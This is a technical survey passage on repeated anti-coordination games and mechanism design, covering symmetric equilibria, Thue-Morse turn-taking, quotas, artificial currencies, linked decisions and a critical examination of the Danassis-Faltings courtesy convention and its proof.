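Kuzmics and colleagues show that when agents are patient, symmetric strategies can produce any division of the payoffs, because the rounds spent breaking symmetry hardly count. They also show that symmetric equilibria cannot sustain all of these divisions.

Suppose the players choose roles with equal probabilities until all their choices differ, and from then on follow any plan they like, however unequal. With two players this happens in half of the rounds, and at δ = 0.99 the delay costs only 1% of the total. As δ approaches 1, symmetric strategies can therefore produce any payoffs that strategies of any kind can. (The delay is much longer in larger groups, because a single clash spoils the round for everyone. Three players succeed in 2 out of 9 rounds, and ten players in about 1 out of 2,760. In the channel game, agents can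 instead settle the channels a few at a time.)

But the players would not want to keep choosing with equal probabilities if one role led to a much better future than another. Kuzmics and colleagues prove this for symmetric Markov equilibria, in which the players use the same probabilities in every round until symmetry breaks, and what happens next depends only on the actions that broke it. For any efficient division that gives some players more than others, every such equilibrium stays at least some fixed distance away, however patient the players are.

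For the proof, suppose an equilibrium did come very close to such a division. The players could lose little to delay, so they would have to break symmetry quickly relative to how fast they discount. One player could then deviate by always choosing the action that leads to the largest share. This makes a round in which all n choices differ less likely, but its probability stays above 1/n of what it was. Since the players lost almost nothing to the original delay, they still lose little to one up to n times as long. The deviator now gets the largest share for certain, instead of each share with equal probability, so it gains by deviating, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

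Suppose two players compete for roles worth 1 and 0, and the winner will get 80% of all later payoffs and the loser 20%. If both chose each role with equal probability, each would expect nearly 0.5 per round, but a player who switched to always asking for the better role would expect nearly 0.8. In equilibrium, both therefore ask for the better role almost every time. They need about 150 rounds to break symmetry at δ = 0.99 and about 1,500 at δ = 0.999. The longer wait cancels the benefit of patience, and in the limit each player expects exactly 0.2, the loser's share. Each would expect 0.5 in the limit only if later payoffs were split equally.

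The theorem for any number of players covers only Markov equilibria, though Kuzmics and colleagues conjecture that it holds for all symmetric equilibria. For this two-player game, they also show that in non-Markov symmetric equilibria, as δ approaches 1, neither the eventual winner nor the eventual loser can expect more than 3/4 of the available payoff, counted from the first round. The payoffs from symmetric Markov equilibria cover one third of the area of feasible payoff pairs, so moderate inequality is possible, but with moderate waste.

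### Two ways of sharing equally

Efficiency alone doesn't tell the players what to do after they break symmetry, because infinitely many schedules divide the payoffs equally or almost equally. Kuzmics and colleagues look for a focal point, Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that stands out enough for people to choose it without communicating. They find two candidates, one as fair as possible and one as simple as possible.

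The fairest schedule for two players uses the Thue-Morse sequence. Write A for a round in which the winner gets the better role and B for one in which the loser does. Start with A, then repeatedly add a copy of the whole sequence with the letters swapped:

A, AB, ABBA, ABBABAAB, …

As δ approaches 1, always giving the better role to the player with the lower discounted total so far produces the same order. At δ = 11/12, the two orders match for at least the first 20 rounds.

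Plain alternation always lets the same player go first in each pair of rounds, so the small advantages add up. In the Thue-Morse order, the second pair reverses the first, the second group of four reverses the first group of four, and so on. With roles worth 1 and 0, the difference between the players' total payoffs is

(1 − δ)(1 − δ²)(1 − δ⁴)(1 − δ⁸)…

and for alternation it is 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9 the difference is 0.003 under the Thue-Morse order and 0.526 under alternation. At δ = 0.99, it is less than a hundred-millionth under the Thue-Morse order and still 0.503 under alternation.

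Other schedules can make the players' payoffs exactly equal for a particular δ, but quite unequal if δ is slightly different. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that for any cycle length, the Thue-Morse order is more equal than every schedule that repeats with that length, provided δ is high enough. The proof does not compare it with schedules that never repeat. They conjecture that the same property holds with more than two players for a similar rule, which gives the best role to the player with the lowest total, the second best to the player with the next lowest, and so on.

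When the game lasts a known, fixed number of rounds, giving the better role to whoever is behind isn't always the fairest rule. Kuzmics and colleagues point this out in correcting an earlier claim of Bhaskar's. At δ = 11/12 with four rounds left, the most equal order of players in the better role is ABBA. With five rounds left it is AABBB, which gives the second round to the player already ahead. The most equal order changes irregularly with the number of rounds left, so people are unlikely to follow it.

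A finite machine that receives no new information from outside cannot produce the Thue-Morse order, because it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, while the Thue-Morse sequence never settles into a repeating cycle. A device that can count rounds without limit can produce the order by numbering the rounds from 0, writing each number in binary and playing A if the number of ones is even. For example, round 6 is 110 in binary, which has two ones, so the device plays A.

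Kuzmics and colleagues measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest machine that can play it. To be efficient when n players are very patient, a symmetric strategy needs at least n + 1 states. It needs one for randomising and one for each of the n roles, because each player must be able to settle on any role. Randomising and then rotating the roles in a fixed order takes exactly n + 1. If no two different combinations of roles add up to the same total, rotation is the only kind of equilibrium that is efficient in the limit with so few states. Roles worth 30, 20 and 10 don't meet this condition, since 30 + 10 = 20 + 20, so two players can instead keep swapping 30 and 10 while the third keeps 20.

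Simplicity matters because players have to trust one another to find the same rule. Kuzmics and colleagues cite experiments by Andreas Blume and Uri Gneezy on a coordination game with nine actions. Some subjects could not work out the best way to play, and others could but weren't confident enough that their partner would. In Kuzmics and colleagues' own laboratory games, pairs of players mostly chose rotation.

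Rotation is slightly inefficient because the player who gets the better role first keeps a small advantage. With roles worth 30 and 1 and δ = 11/12, each player asks for the better role with probability 0.625, so they clash a little more often than if they chose each role with equal probability. This lowers their expected payoff by 1%, the largest loss across the five sets of payoffs used in the experiments.

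The loss is similar in the channel game. The table gives the exact symmetric equilibria for two agents with δ = 0.9 and c = 1.

| Convention | Winner's total | Loser's total | Access probability | Average number of collisions | Each agent's expected total | Price of anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 10 | 0 | 0.909 | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Turn-taking | 5.263 | 4.737 | 0.432 | 0.38 | 4.186 | 1.19 |
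| Thue-Morse order | 5.001 | 4.999 | 0.353 | 0.27 | 4.225 | 1.18 |

Switching from turn-taking to the Thue-Morse order adds only 0.04 to each agent's expected payoff, but it reduces the incentive to deviate by more. If agents access with probability 0.353 and then alternate, either could gain 0.25 by insisting on going first. If they access with the same probability and then follow the Thue-Morse order, going first gives almost no advantage, and neither could gain as much as 0.001 by deviating.

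## Quotas and artificial currency

A bully can exploit a courteous convention because nothing limits how often it transmits on a channel it has won. Suppose 16 agents share 4 channels, δ = 0.99, and agents back off with some fixed probability after a collision. A bully that never backs off soon has a channel to itself, worth 100 in total, compared with 25 for an equal share. If each agent may transmit only once in every cycle of four rounds, the bully can get at most 1/(1 − δ⁴), or 25.38. Once every agent has a slot, even the last agent in the cycle gets 24.62, so it could gain at most 0.75 from a better slot. For a cycle of K rounds, the difference in payoff between the first and last slots is (1 − δᴷ⁻¹)/(1 − δᴷ), which is less than the value of one transmission at any δ.

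With the cap in place, following the convention is close to a best response. The agents still need a reason to respect the cap.

### A price per use

In the market convention of Cigler and Faltings, agents again settle who uses which resource separately for each of the K values of the public signal, one of which comes up at random in each round. One channel therefore works like K channels, each open a Kth of the time. Each successful access has a fixed price, high enough that an agent wants only its share, which is a resource at one signal value. Winning a slot is then worth 1 + δ/(K(1 − δ)), which is one transmission now and a 1 in K chance of another in each later round.

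With two agents, one channel, two signal values, δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the first agent to get through expects 5.5 in total, and the other, which takes the other signal value, expects 4.5. Before that, each agent accesses the channel with probability 1/2 and expects 4.09, so the price of anonymity is 10/8.18, or 1.22. Turn-taking does slightly better, at 1.19, because the agents know that the loser's turn comes next. With the random signal, however, the winner is always ahead by exactly one transmission, so when c = 1 a fair coin is the exact equilibrium at every δ. Under strict alternation, an agent can gain 0.215 by deviating from the same coin.

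For larger games, Cigler and Faltings compute the price of anonymity numerically. With six agents, three channels, two signal values and δ = 0.9, it rises from about 1.7 to about 2.6 as the collision cost c goes from 0 to 5. Impatient agents do much worse because their game is close to a single round, in which symmetric play is worth nothing. With c = 1, the six agents settle in just under eight rounds on average. This number hardly depends on δ, whereas under the bourgeois convention it does.

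These results depend on an agent valuing each further access less, which is not the case in the basic channel game. Suppose the first access in a cycle is worth 3 to an agent and a second is worth 1.5. At a price of 2, the agent gains 1 from the first and would lose 0.5 on the second, so it stops at one. If every access were worth the same, any price that deterred a second access would also deter the first. Cigler and Faltings suggest that a central authority could find the right price by adjusting it according to how fast the agents settle. The payoffs in their calculations don't include the price, so either a win worth 1 has to mean 1 after payment, or the authority has to return the money in a way that doesn't depend on use.

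### A monitor and a quota

Danassis and Faltings keep the payoff of 1 for every access and replace the price with a quota. They set the number of signal values to K = ⌈N/R⌉, the number of agents per resource rounded up, and allow each agent to access a resource at only one value. The values repeat in a fixed cycle, and each channel provides one slot at each value. With 16 agents and 4 channels, K is 4 and the agents fill all 16 slots. With 17 agents, K is 5, so three of the 20 slots stay empty. An agent would gain by using an empty slot, so the quota must stay in force even after every agent has settled.

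They argue that bullying makes it impossible for a fully decentralised scheme to be both efficient and fair. That is too strong for agents that can see who transmits, because those agents can rotate in an exact equilibrium. But the agents in their model know only their own actions and payoffs, so they can't tell whether another agent has taken two slots, and somebody outside the game has to keep count.

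Monitoring authorities enforce the quotas. A single authority can cover all resources, as a port authority does, or each resource can have its own, such as a wireless access point. Each authority records successful accesses to the resources it monitors and may also tell agents whether a resource is free. It does no planning and doesn't know what the agents want. In the simplest version, the authorities share a log of successes in the current cycle. If an agent exceeds its quota, they punish it alone (an access point can stop relaying its packets, for example) or deny access to everyone.

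Danassis and Faltings also describe a version with artificial cash, for cases where agents should stay anonymous at each access:

1. Every agent that joins gets the same amount of cash, m, and the fee for every resource starts at m.
2. To access a resource, an agent pays the fee.
3. If it gets through, the authority refunds the fee less a small commission, a fraction ξ. If it collides, it gets the whole fee back and can try again at another signal value.
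4. At the end of each cycle, the authorities lower the fee by the same fraction ξ.

With m = 100 and a commission of 1%, an agent that gains access in the first cycle has 99 left and can't afford a second access at 100. In the next cycle the fee is 99, which is exactly what the agent has.

An agent that sits out the first cycle can access twice in the second, because it gets its refund before the next round. It still has 100 when the fee is 99, so after one access and the refund it has 99.01, enough to access again. After that it is back to one access per cycle. Danassis and Faltings instead consider an agent that waits until its cash covers two fees at once, which takes 69 cycles if the fee falls by 1% per cycle. By then the others have settled, and a second access would only collide with one of them.

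The cash therefore limits use over time, not within each cycle. This is mostly harmless, and even fair to an agent that lost the first cycle to collisions. However, the price of an access (the commission) falls by ξ per cycle, so saved cash in effect earns interest at that rate. Saving is worthwhile only if the interest exceeds the agent's discounting over a cycle. At K = 4, an agent with δ = 0.99 discounts by about 4% per cycle and has no reason to save at ξ = 1%. An agent with δ = 0.999 discounts by 0.4% and would save if there were free slots to spend the cash on. Danassis and Faltings propose keeping ξ close to 0 or, if that is impractical, replacing the currency at regular intervals so that savings expire.

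The cash does not physically keep anyone off a channel, and Danassis and Faltings say that the scheme still needs punishments. Their proof assumes that these work, so that no agent accesses a resource at more than one signal value per cycle, and bounds the best response at 1/(1 − δᴷ). In their simulations, a flag in the program stops an agent from accessing again after a success. They don't say how severe the punishment must be or how reliably the authority must notice violations. By the formula for punishment phases, permanent exclusion would deter a second access per cycle at δ = 0.99 and K = 4 if the authority caught a little over 4% of such violations. The assumption is therefore not demanding when exclusion is possible, but it is more doubtful if an excluded agent can rejoin under a new name and collect a fresh endowment.

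### Rationing claims

A quota of one slot per cycle treats all slots alike, but an agent may need the channel far more in some rounds than in others. Suppose two agents share a channel, and in each round a transmission is worth 3 to an agent if its message is urgent and 1 if it is ordinary, each with probability 1/2. Only the agent knows which. If they alternate, each gets 2 every second round, or 1 per round. If the channel always went to an agent with an urgent message when there was one, each would get 1.25 per round. Asking the agents whether their messages are urgent doesn't help, because in a single round both would say yes.

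*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) solves this by linking T independent copies of a decision and requiring each agent's reports over all T to match the known distribution of its preferences. Here each agent must say "urgent" in exactly half of the rounds. The mechanism treats the reports as true and breaks ties with a coin flip. An agent gets the channel with probability 3/4 if it says "urgent" and 1/4 if it says "ordinary". Moving an "urgent" claim from an urgent round to an ordinary one therefore lowers its expected payoff by 1/2 × (3 − 1) = 1, so it does best by being as truthful as the quota allows.

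The ration forces an agent to misreport in some rounds, because its messages are rarely urgent in exactly half of them. On average, it has to misreport in about 4 of 100 rounds (4%), or about 40 of 10,000 (0.4%). The share of misreported rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, which is also the general rate that Jackson and Sonnenschein give. For bargaining between a buyer and a seller, *A note on linked bargaining* achieves an exponential rate with a slightly richer set of reports.

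Their theorem concerns exact Bayesian equilibria, in which each agent's strategy is a best response on average over the others' private preferences. Only the outcome is approximate, and its shortfall from the efficient one goes to zero as T grows. The target rule has to be Pareto efficient in advance, meaning that no other rule would give one agent a higher expected payoff without lowering another's. Otherwise agents might gain by swapping their reports between decisions. All equilibria, not just the truthful ones, give nearly the target payoffs, and a group of agents that deviates together gains almost nothing. If the decisions come one after another and agents discount future payoffs, each agent still gets within ε of its target per decision, provided T is large enough and δ is high enough for that T.

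Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, corrected the theorem's claim that there is an equilibrium in which agents lie as rarely as the ration permits. With three types of preference, A, B and C, and three decisions, an agent must report each type once. If its true types are A, A and B, it could lie only once by reporting A, C and B. But if claiming C in the second decision would lead to a terrible outcome, the agent prefers to report A, B and C and lie twice. With k types, the number of lies can be up to k − 1 times the minimum. The fraction of lies still goes to zero, so the main conclusions stand.

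### Spending credits

Rationing claims requires the designer to know how often each agent has urgent needs. Artificial currency lets the agents judge more of this themselves. Each agent gets a budget of credits that are worthless outside the scheme and spends them on the rounds that matter most to it. Food banks in the United States use such a system to share out donations, and some universities use one to allocate course places.

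*From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies*, by Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer, shows how to build an artificial-currency scheme from any one-round mechanism that uses real money. According to *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), a planner estimates how much each agent would spend if the monetary auction ran for the whole horizon, and gives each agent about that many credits. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) describes a similar procedure for goods that several agents enjoy at once. In each round, the planner runs the monetary mechanism and charges the agents in credits. Once an agent's budget falls below the largest possible charge, its reports count as zero.

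Here the equilibrium is approximate. In *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies*, both the gain from misreporting and the loss of performance vanish as the horizon grows. In *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, Blanchard and Jaillet (2024) find a welfare loss of about 1/T per round when values are discrete, and a gain from misreporting of up to about √(log T/T) per round. Ignoring constants, this bound on the gain is 0.03 per round for T = 10,000, or 300 over the whole horizon, and the total grows with T.

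Blanchard and Jaillet use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which agents must play exact best responses after every history, given reasonable beliefs about one another's private information. Their planner tracks the future payoff it has promised each agent, raising the promise when the agent gives up a round and lowering it when the agent takes one. The welfare loss is at most about 1/√T per round, or √(1 − δ) with discounting and no final round. For discrete values this is usually the best possible rate. So the mechanism with the smaller welfare loss achieves it by tolerating some gain from lying, and requiring exact incentives makes the welfare loss larger.

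The loss falls faster when the planner can keep its promises without giving up much total value. If two agents often value a round almost equally, the planner can give it to whichever agent it owes. When values vary smoothly and overlap, the loss is about 1/T, or 1 − δ. When exact ties are common, as in the example with urgent and ordinary messages, the loss shrinks exponentially as δ approaches 1. A finite horizon rules out this exponential rate, because too few rounds remain near the end for the planner to keep its promises.

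### What an agent can secure on its own

Equilibrium results describe an agent's payoff when the others follow their equilibrium strategies, but there are also results on what it can secure when they don't. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2019), in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market*, study repeated first-price auctions in credits, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. They compare an agent's payoff with its ideal utility, the most it could get by choosing its favourite rounds while taking no more than its share of the rounds. Whatever the others do, an agent can secure half of its ideal utility, minus an amount that vanishes as the horizon grows, without knowing anything about the others' preferences.

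Suppose ten agents share a channel, and in each round an agent has a message with probability 1/10, worth 1. If they rotate, each agent gets only 0.01 per round, because its turn usually comes when it has nothing to send. Its ideal utility is 0.1, and the auction guarantees it half of that, 0.05. The guarantee is less useful when needs are steady. In the two-agent example with urgent and ordinary messages, half of the ideal utility is 0.75 per round, less than the 1 that each agent gets from alternating.

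Several different mechanisms reached one half, and the figure was hard to beat until Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Online Resource Sharing*, improved on it with randomised bids. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, uses a different benchmark, the "fair floor". This is the payoff an agent with a 1/n share of the credits would get if it competed against n − 1 copies of itself and the channel always went to whoever valued it most. It is 0.065 per round for the ten agents and 1.25 for the two. In both cases this is the most that identical agents could each get if they shared equally with no private information.

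Even if all the other agents collude, an agent can secure its fair floor over T rounds, minus an error that grows no faster than √T if values are bounded. This is possible because, under the first-price rule, a coalition must spend more credits than the agent bid each time it outbids the agent, so it can't do this indefinitely. The agent needs to know only the distribution of its own values, but the strategy is not simple because its bids depend on the rounds left and its current share of the credits.

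This guarantee also limits how bad an equilibrium can be. An agent in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium could always switch to the secure strategy, so its payoff must be at least the guaranteed amount, or that amount minus ε in an approximate equilibrium with tolerance ε. Csóka concludes that in the limit no feasible allocation could multiply every agent's equilibrium payoff by more than 1.283, and that this also holds for approximate equilibria whose total tolerance grows more slowly than T.

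Other recent work changes what agents can buy with credits or what happens to the credits they spend. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) covers resources that an agent may need for several rounds in a row. In *To Spend or to Gain* (2024), the scheme can redistribute the credits that winners spend among the agents, so that the game can continue without a fixed end. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) studies a single round in which agents divide their credits among several items, and an agent's chance of getting an item rises with its share of the credits on that item. The paper's constant-factor bound on the agents' total surplus holds at every Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

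### Who enforces the rule

Danassis and Faltings call their convention self-enforcing because following it is an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium, but the game includes the authorities and their punishments. In the same sense, paying for parking is self-enforcing in a town with enough wardens. The claim is true and useful, since it means that it is enough to monitor the agents' total use, without checking whether they follow the back-off rule. It is weaker than the claim for alternation on a channel, where the collision itself harms an intruder.

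Part of the arrangement works like alternation. Once 16 agents have settled into the 16 slots, every round is a stage equilibrium, and no agent gains by intruding on an owner that holds firm. But courteous owners don't hold firm, and without the authorities, an intruder with δ = 0.99 and c = 1 would profit if owners gave way after more than about 4% of collisions. The authorities therefore have to stay as long as the agents remain courteous, even after they have settled.

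Unlike agents that punish one another, an outside authority has no payoffs in the model, so its threats are credible by assumption. A real port authority might prefer to sell a second slot to a good customer. Checking the whole arrangement would require adding the authority to the game as a player.

With scarce channels, symmetric agents expect 0 under the bourgeois convention, so they would all accept the authority and its quota before play starts. Jackson and Sonnenschein also let any agent reject the whole set of decisions after seeing the results, in which case everyone gets a default outcome. If the efficient rule beats the default on average, the chance that anyone rejects goes to zero as the number of decisions grows. This doesn't extend to rejecting decisions one at a time, because an agent could then lie selectively and turn down the results it disliked.

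Agents can enforce some quotas without an outside body. Suppose the two agents with urgent and ordinary messages announce their claims publicly before each round, and a public coin breaks ties. Both keep count and treat any "urgent" claim beyond the ration as ordinary. The agent with the better claim then accesses the channel and the other stays off. Neither gains by ignoring the result, since intruding causes a collision and staying off wastes a transmission. The agents must be able to tell one another apart, which identical agents can't do until they have broken symmetry. Credits can work in the same way if everyone sees the bids and budgets. A cap on use is harder for the agents to enforce than a cap on claims when slots are empty, because they can disregard an excess claim, but an agent that exceeds its cap in an empty slot doesn't cause a collision.

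## The courtesy convention and its proof

A quota limits how much each agent can take, but the agents still have to work out who gets which slot. Under the courtesy convention of Danassis and Faltings, they try slots at random and back off with a fixed probability when they collide. The claim is that a sufficiently patient agent subject to the quota can gain only a small share of its payoff by departing from this rule.

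### The learning rule

Each agent keeps a table with one entry for each of the K signal values. An entry is either one of the R resources or an instruction to stay off. At the start, the agent fills in every entry at random, with these R + 1 options equally likely. In each round, it looks up the entry for the current signal value.

1. If the entry names a resource and the agent has not yet had a success in this cycle, it accesses that resource.
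2. If it collides, it changes the entry to "stay off" with probability p. Otherwise it keeps the entry and tries again when the same signal value comes round.
3. If it gets through, it keeps the entry and accesses nothing else until the next cycle.
4. If the entry is "stay off", the agent picks a resource at random and listens to it. If the resource is free, the agent writes it into the entry and tries it in the next cycle.

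The agent doesn't need to know the discount factor δ, the collision cost c or who its rivals are. It learns only whether its own access succeeded and whether the one resource it listened to was free.

With 16 agents and 4 channels, K is 4 and about 13 agents transmit in the first round, roughly three per channel. Each channel has only an 11% chance of carrying exactly one transmission. The agents that collided then drop out at random. If only one remains, it keeps the channel for that signal value. If they all drop out, the channel falls silent, every agent that listens to it tries it in the next cycle, and the process starts again.

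Steps 1, 2 and 4 come from *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014), which does not limit how many signal values an agent can win. Without a limit, an agent wins each value with probability R/N, so in the example nearly a third of the agents get no slot. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 if all agents have the same number of slots and 1/N if one agent has them all. Their formula gives 0.57 for the example, and the index exceeds 0.9 only with more than 27 signal values. Step 3 gives an index of 1 with only four values.

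### Two theorems

Cigler and Faltings proved an earlier theorem about their market convention, in which a price makes each agent want a resource at only one signal value. Every agent without a slot accesses a resource with the same constant probability until all the slots have owners. The theorem states that for any ε > 0 there is a discount factor δ₀ < 1 such that, whenever δ₀ ≤ δ < 1, an agent following this rule expects more than 1 − ε times the payoff of a best response.

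Danassis and Faltings prove the same for courtesy under a quota. Write Uₙ for agent n's expected discounted total payoff, σᵖ for the courteous strategy and σ* for the best response to it. For every ε > 0 there is a δ₀ such that, for all δ from δ₀ up to 1,

Uₙ(σᵖ, everybody else courteous) > (1 − ε) · Uₙ(σ*, everybody else courteous).

The result holds for any fixed back-off probability p strictly between 0 and 1. The threshold δ₀ depends on ε, N, R, K, c and p, and neither theorem gives a value for it.

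### The argument

The proof gives an upper bound on the best response's payoff and a lower bound on courtesy's payoff, then shows that the two bounds converge as δ approaches 1.

The quota provides the ceiling. An agent can get through at most once in every K rounds, so it earns at most

1 + δᴷ + δ²ᴷ + … = 1/(1 − δᴷ).

For the floor, suppose that the agents take X rounds to settle. At worst, a courteous agent does nothing but collide until then and afterwards gets through once per cycle. Danassis and Faltings put its payoff at no less than

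(−c(1 − δᴷˣ) + δˣ) / (1 − δᴷ).

X is random, and only its expected value E is easy to bound. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function such as δˣ is at least its value at the average, so replacing X by E can only lower the floor. For example, if the agents settle either at once or after 200 rounds, each with probability 1/2, then E is 100. At δ = 0.99, the average of δˣ is 0.57, while δ¹⁰⁰ is only 0.37.

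Dividing the floor by the ceiling leaves

−c(1 − δᴷᴱ) + δᴱ.

As δ tends to 1, both powers of δ tend to 1, and so does the ratio. For any ε, the ratio therefore exceeds 1 − ε once δ is high enough.

This last step works only because E doesn't change with δ, which follows from courteous agents backing off with the same probability however patient they are. Under the exact bourgeois equilibrium, more patient agents take longer to settle, which cancels the benefit of patience.

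### How long the agents take to settle

For one resource and one signal value, a fraction p of the remaining competitors leaves on average each time the value comes up, so their number falls to one or zero after roughly (1/p) log N occurrences. Danassis and Faltings prove that one agent rather than none remains with probability at least 2(1 − p)/(2 − p), a bound that is exact for two competitors. Cigler and Faltings earlier gave the weaker bound 1 − p.

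For R resources and K signal values, the expected number of rounds is, up to a constant factor, at most

(K log K + 2K) · R · (2 − p)/(2(1 − p)) · ((1/p) log N + R).

The factor K log K + 2K comes from the earlier setting, where signal values come up at random and the agents may wait a long time for the last one to settle. With p fixed and K = ⌈N/R⌉, the bound becomes N(log⌈N/R⌉ + 1)(log N + R), so for a given number of resources it grows only a little faster than the number of agents.

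A high p clears a crowded channel quickly but makes it more likely that everybody leaves. If agents vastly outnumber resources, the R in the last bracket hardly matters, and p = 2 − √2, about 0.586, minimises the bound. An earlier workshop paper, *Courtesy as a Means to Anti-coordinate* (Danassis and Faltings, 2018), used the weaker bound, which gives 0.5. Neither value is necessarily the best in practice, because each minimises an upper bound in an extreme case. With 16 agents and 4 channels, for example, log N is about 2.8, less than R, so R still matters.

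### Checking the steps

The ceiling holds only if the authority's punishments work. The proof also claims, unnecessarily, that a best response earns at least as much against other best responses as against courteous agents. This may be false, since stubborn rivals can cause more collisions. But the ceiling doesn't depend on this claim, because an agent can succeed at most once per cycle whatever the others do. The ceiling does need a small correction for subgames that start mid-cycle, because an agent could use the last slot of one cycle and the first slot of the next. This adds less than one transmission.

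Subgame perfection requires the floor to hold after every history. Past play matters only through the agents' tables and who has already succeeded in the current cycle, so the proof needs a bound on the settling time from every such state. Cigler and Faltings prove this kind of bound for a single contest with any number of competitors. They treat the K signal values as separate contests, but step 3 of the courtesy rule links them. An agent that holds a slot late in the cycle may find a free resource at an earlier signal value. Once it succeeds there, step 3 makes it abandon the late slot, and a new contest begins.

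The gap can be closed by taking the signal values in order. At the first signal value of a cycle, no agent has yet had a success, so step 3 has no effect and the contest runs as if it were the only one. Its winners keep their slots for good. The second value then settles among the remaining agents, and so on. If a single contest takes at most T occurrences of its signal value on average from any starting point, the whole system settles within KT cycles on average, or K²T rounds. This bound is cruder than the published one, but it is finite and doesn't depend on δ, which is all the theorem needs. Agents don't know each other's tables, but the bound holds for every possible state, so it also holds on average whatever an agent believes about those tables.

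The unit of time in the floor is also a problem. The term δᴷˣ treats X as a number of cycles with one collision in each, while δˣ treats it as a number of rounds. A courteous agent can collide in every round, because only a success stops it from trying again. The 2018 version and Cigler and Faltings's theorem both count a collision in every round. The 2019 formula counts the same number of collisions but spreads them over K times as many rounds, so discounting makes the loss from them look smaller. The table shows the guaranteed share of the ceiling under each method, for E = 100, K = 4 and c = 1.

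| δ | 2019 formula | One collision in every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.62 | −2.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.575 | 0.525 |
| 0.9998 | 0.903 | 0.901 |
| 0.99998 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The mistake is harmless in the limit, but at δ = 0.99 the 2019 formula puts the floor much too high. When δ is close to 1, both versions are approximately 1 − (1 − δ)E(1 + cK), so courtesy is sure to pass with tolerance ε once

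1 − δ is about ε/(E(1 + cK)).

For a tolerance of 10% in the example, 1 − δ must be about 0.1/500, so δ must be about 0.9998. If δ is the probability of another round, the game must last about 5,000 rounds on average.

The tolerance is relative, so at δ = 0.9998 and K = 4, where the ceiling is about 1,250, a tolerance of 10% permits a gain of 125 transmissions. The same argument bounds the gain in total payoff. The ceiling exceeds the floor by at most about E(c + 1/K), plus a transmission or two for timing within the cycle. In the example this is about 126 transmissions at any δ. With more patience, the gain becomes a smaller share of the payoff, but the proof does not show that the gain itself shrinks.

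### Payoffs at δ = 0.99

Danassis and Faltings simulated the convention with δ = 0.99, c = 1 and p = 2 − √2. They set R = K and N = R × K, which gives one slot per agent, and averaged over 128 runs. The third column of the table gives their payoffs. The other payoff columns give the ceiling, the payoff from never accessing anything, and the payoff of an agent that insists on one slot. These follow from the model and are not theirs.

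| Agents | R = K | Courtesy, simulated | Ceiling | Always staying off | Insisting on one slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 45.4 | 50.3 | 0 | 47.6 |
| 16 | 4 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 0 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 8 | −5.3 | 12.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 256 | 16 | −23.0 | 6.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the two larger systems, a courteous agent has a negative expected payoff, so it would do better by never using a channel. The best response has a positive expected payoff, so no ε below 1 satisfies the theorem's inequality. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only above δ₀, but it means that δ₀ is above 0.99 in these systems, whatever the value of ε below 1.

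The insisting agent picks one channel and transmits on it at the first signal value of every cycle, never backing off, and does not transmit at any other value. It never exceeds its quota. With 16 agents, each of the other 15 starts on the same channel at that value with probability 1/5 and leaves after each collision with probability 0.586. No other agents join, because they hear that the channel is busy. After j collisions, the channel is clear of other agents with probability (1 − 0.414ʲ/5)¹⁵. The insisting agent collides between two and three times on average and then keeps the slot permanently.

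This gives a lower limit on the tolerance. In the 16-agent system, an agent can gain at least 5.0 transmissions by insisting, or 24% of what it then earns, and the ceiling limits the relative gain to 38%. In the 4-agent system, the relative gain is between about 5% and 10%, so "approximate equilibrium" is a fair description there at δ = 0.99. The quota stops a bully from keeping a whole channel, but it can still take the first slot with little loss because courteous rivals yield.

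Danassis and Faltings tried five values of the back-off probability p, from 0.1 to 0.9, and none gives a positive payoff in the two larger systems. For 256 agents the best value was 0.9, which gives −19.4. They found no significant difference in settling time, but more collisions when p was low. With p = 0.1, the 16-agent payoff falls from 15.6 to −4.7.

These figures also include no penalty for listening. When the simulation subtracts 1 from an agent's payoff for each round of listening, as much as for a collision, the payoffs drop to 20.0, −22.4, −50.6 and −72.6. Courtesy then does worse than staying off without listening, even with 16 agents.

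### The indifference period

In many applications a short delay does no harm. For instance, a sensor reading may stay useful for a few minutes, and it doesn't matter when within that time it gets through. Danassis and Faltings model this with an indifference period, a number of initial rounds in which δ is 1. They let its length grow in proportion to R × N × K.

By Markov's inequality, the probability that the agents need longer than this period to settle is at most the expected settling time divided by the length of the period. This ratio is on the order of (log⌈N/R⌉ + 1)(log N + R)/N, which goes to 0 as the number of agents per resource grows. The result is weak for small systems, because with 16 agents and 4 channels the expression is already about 1 before multiplying by the unknown constant.

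The period raises the simulated payoffs to 53.3, 79.0, 502.5 and 4,057.5. Most of the increase comes from having more undiscounted rounds. The payoffs fit a period of exactly RNK rounds, so the payoff lost to settling can be calculated. The equal share in the table is what each agent would get on average if every slot carried a transmission from the first round on.

| Agents | Indifference period (rounds) | Equal share | Courtesy, simulated | Cost of settling |
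|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 58.0 | 53.3 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 256 | 89.0 | 79.0 | 10.0 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 524.5 | 502.5 | 22.0 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 4,102.3 | 4,057.5 | 44.8 |

The 2018 version used a longer period and p = 0.5. With 256 agents, its payoff was 62,451, compared with 62,500 for an equal share of its million simulated rounds. An agent therefore lost about 49 transmissions to settling, close to the 45 in the table.

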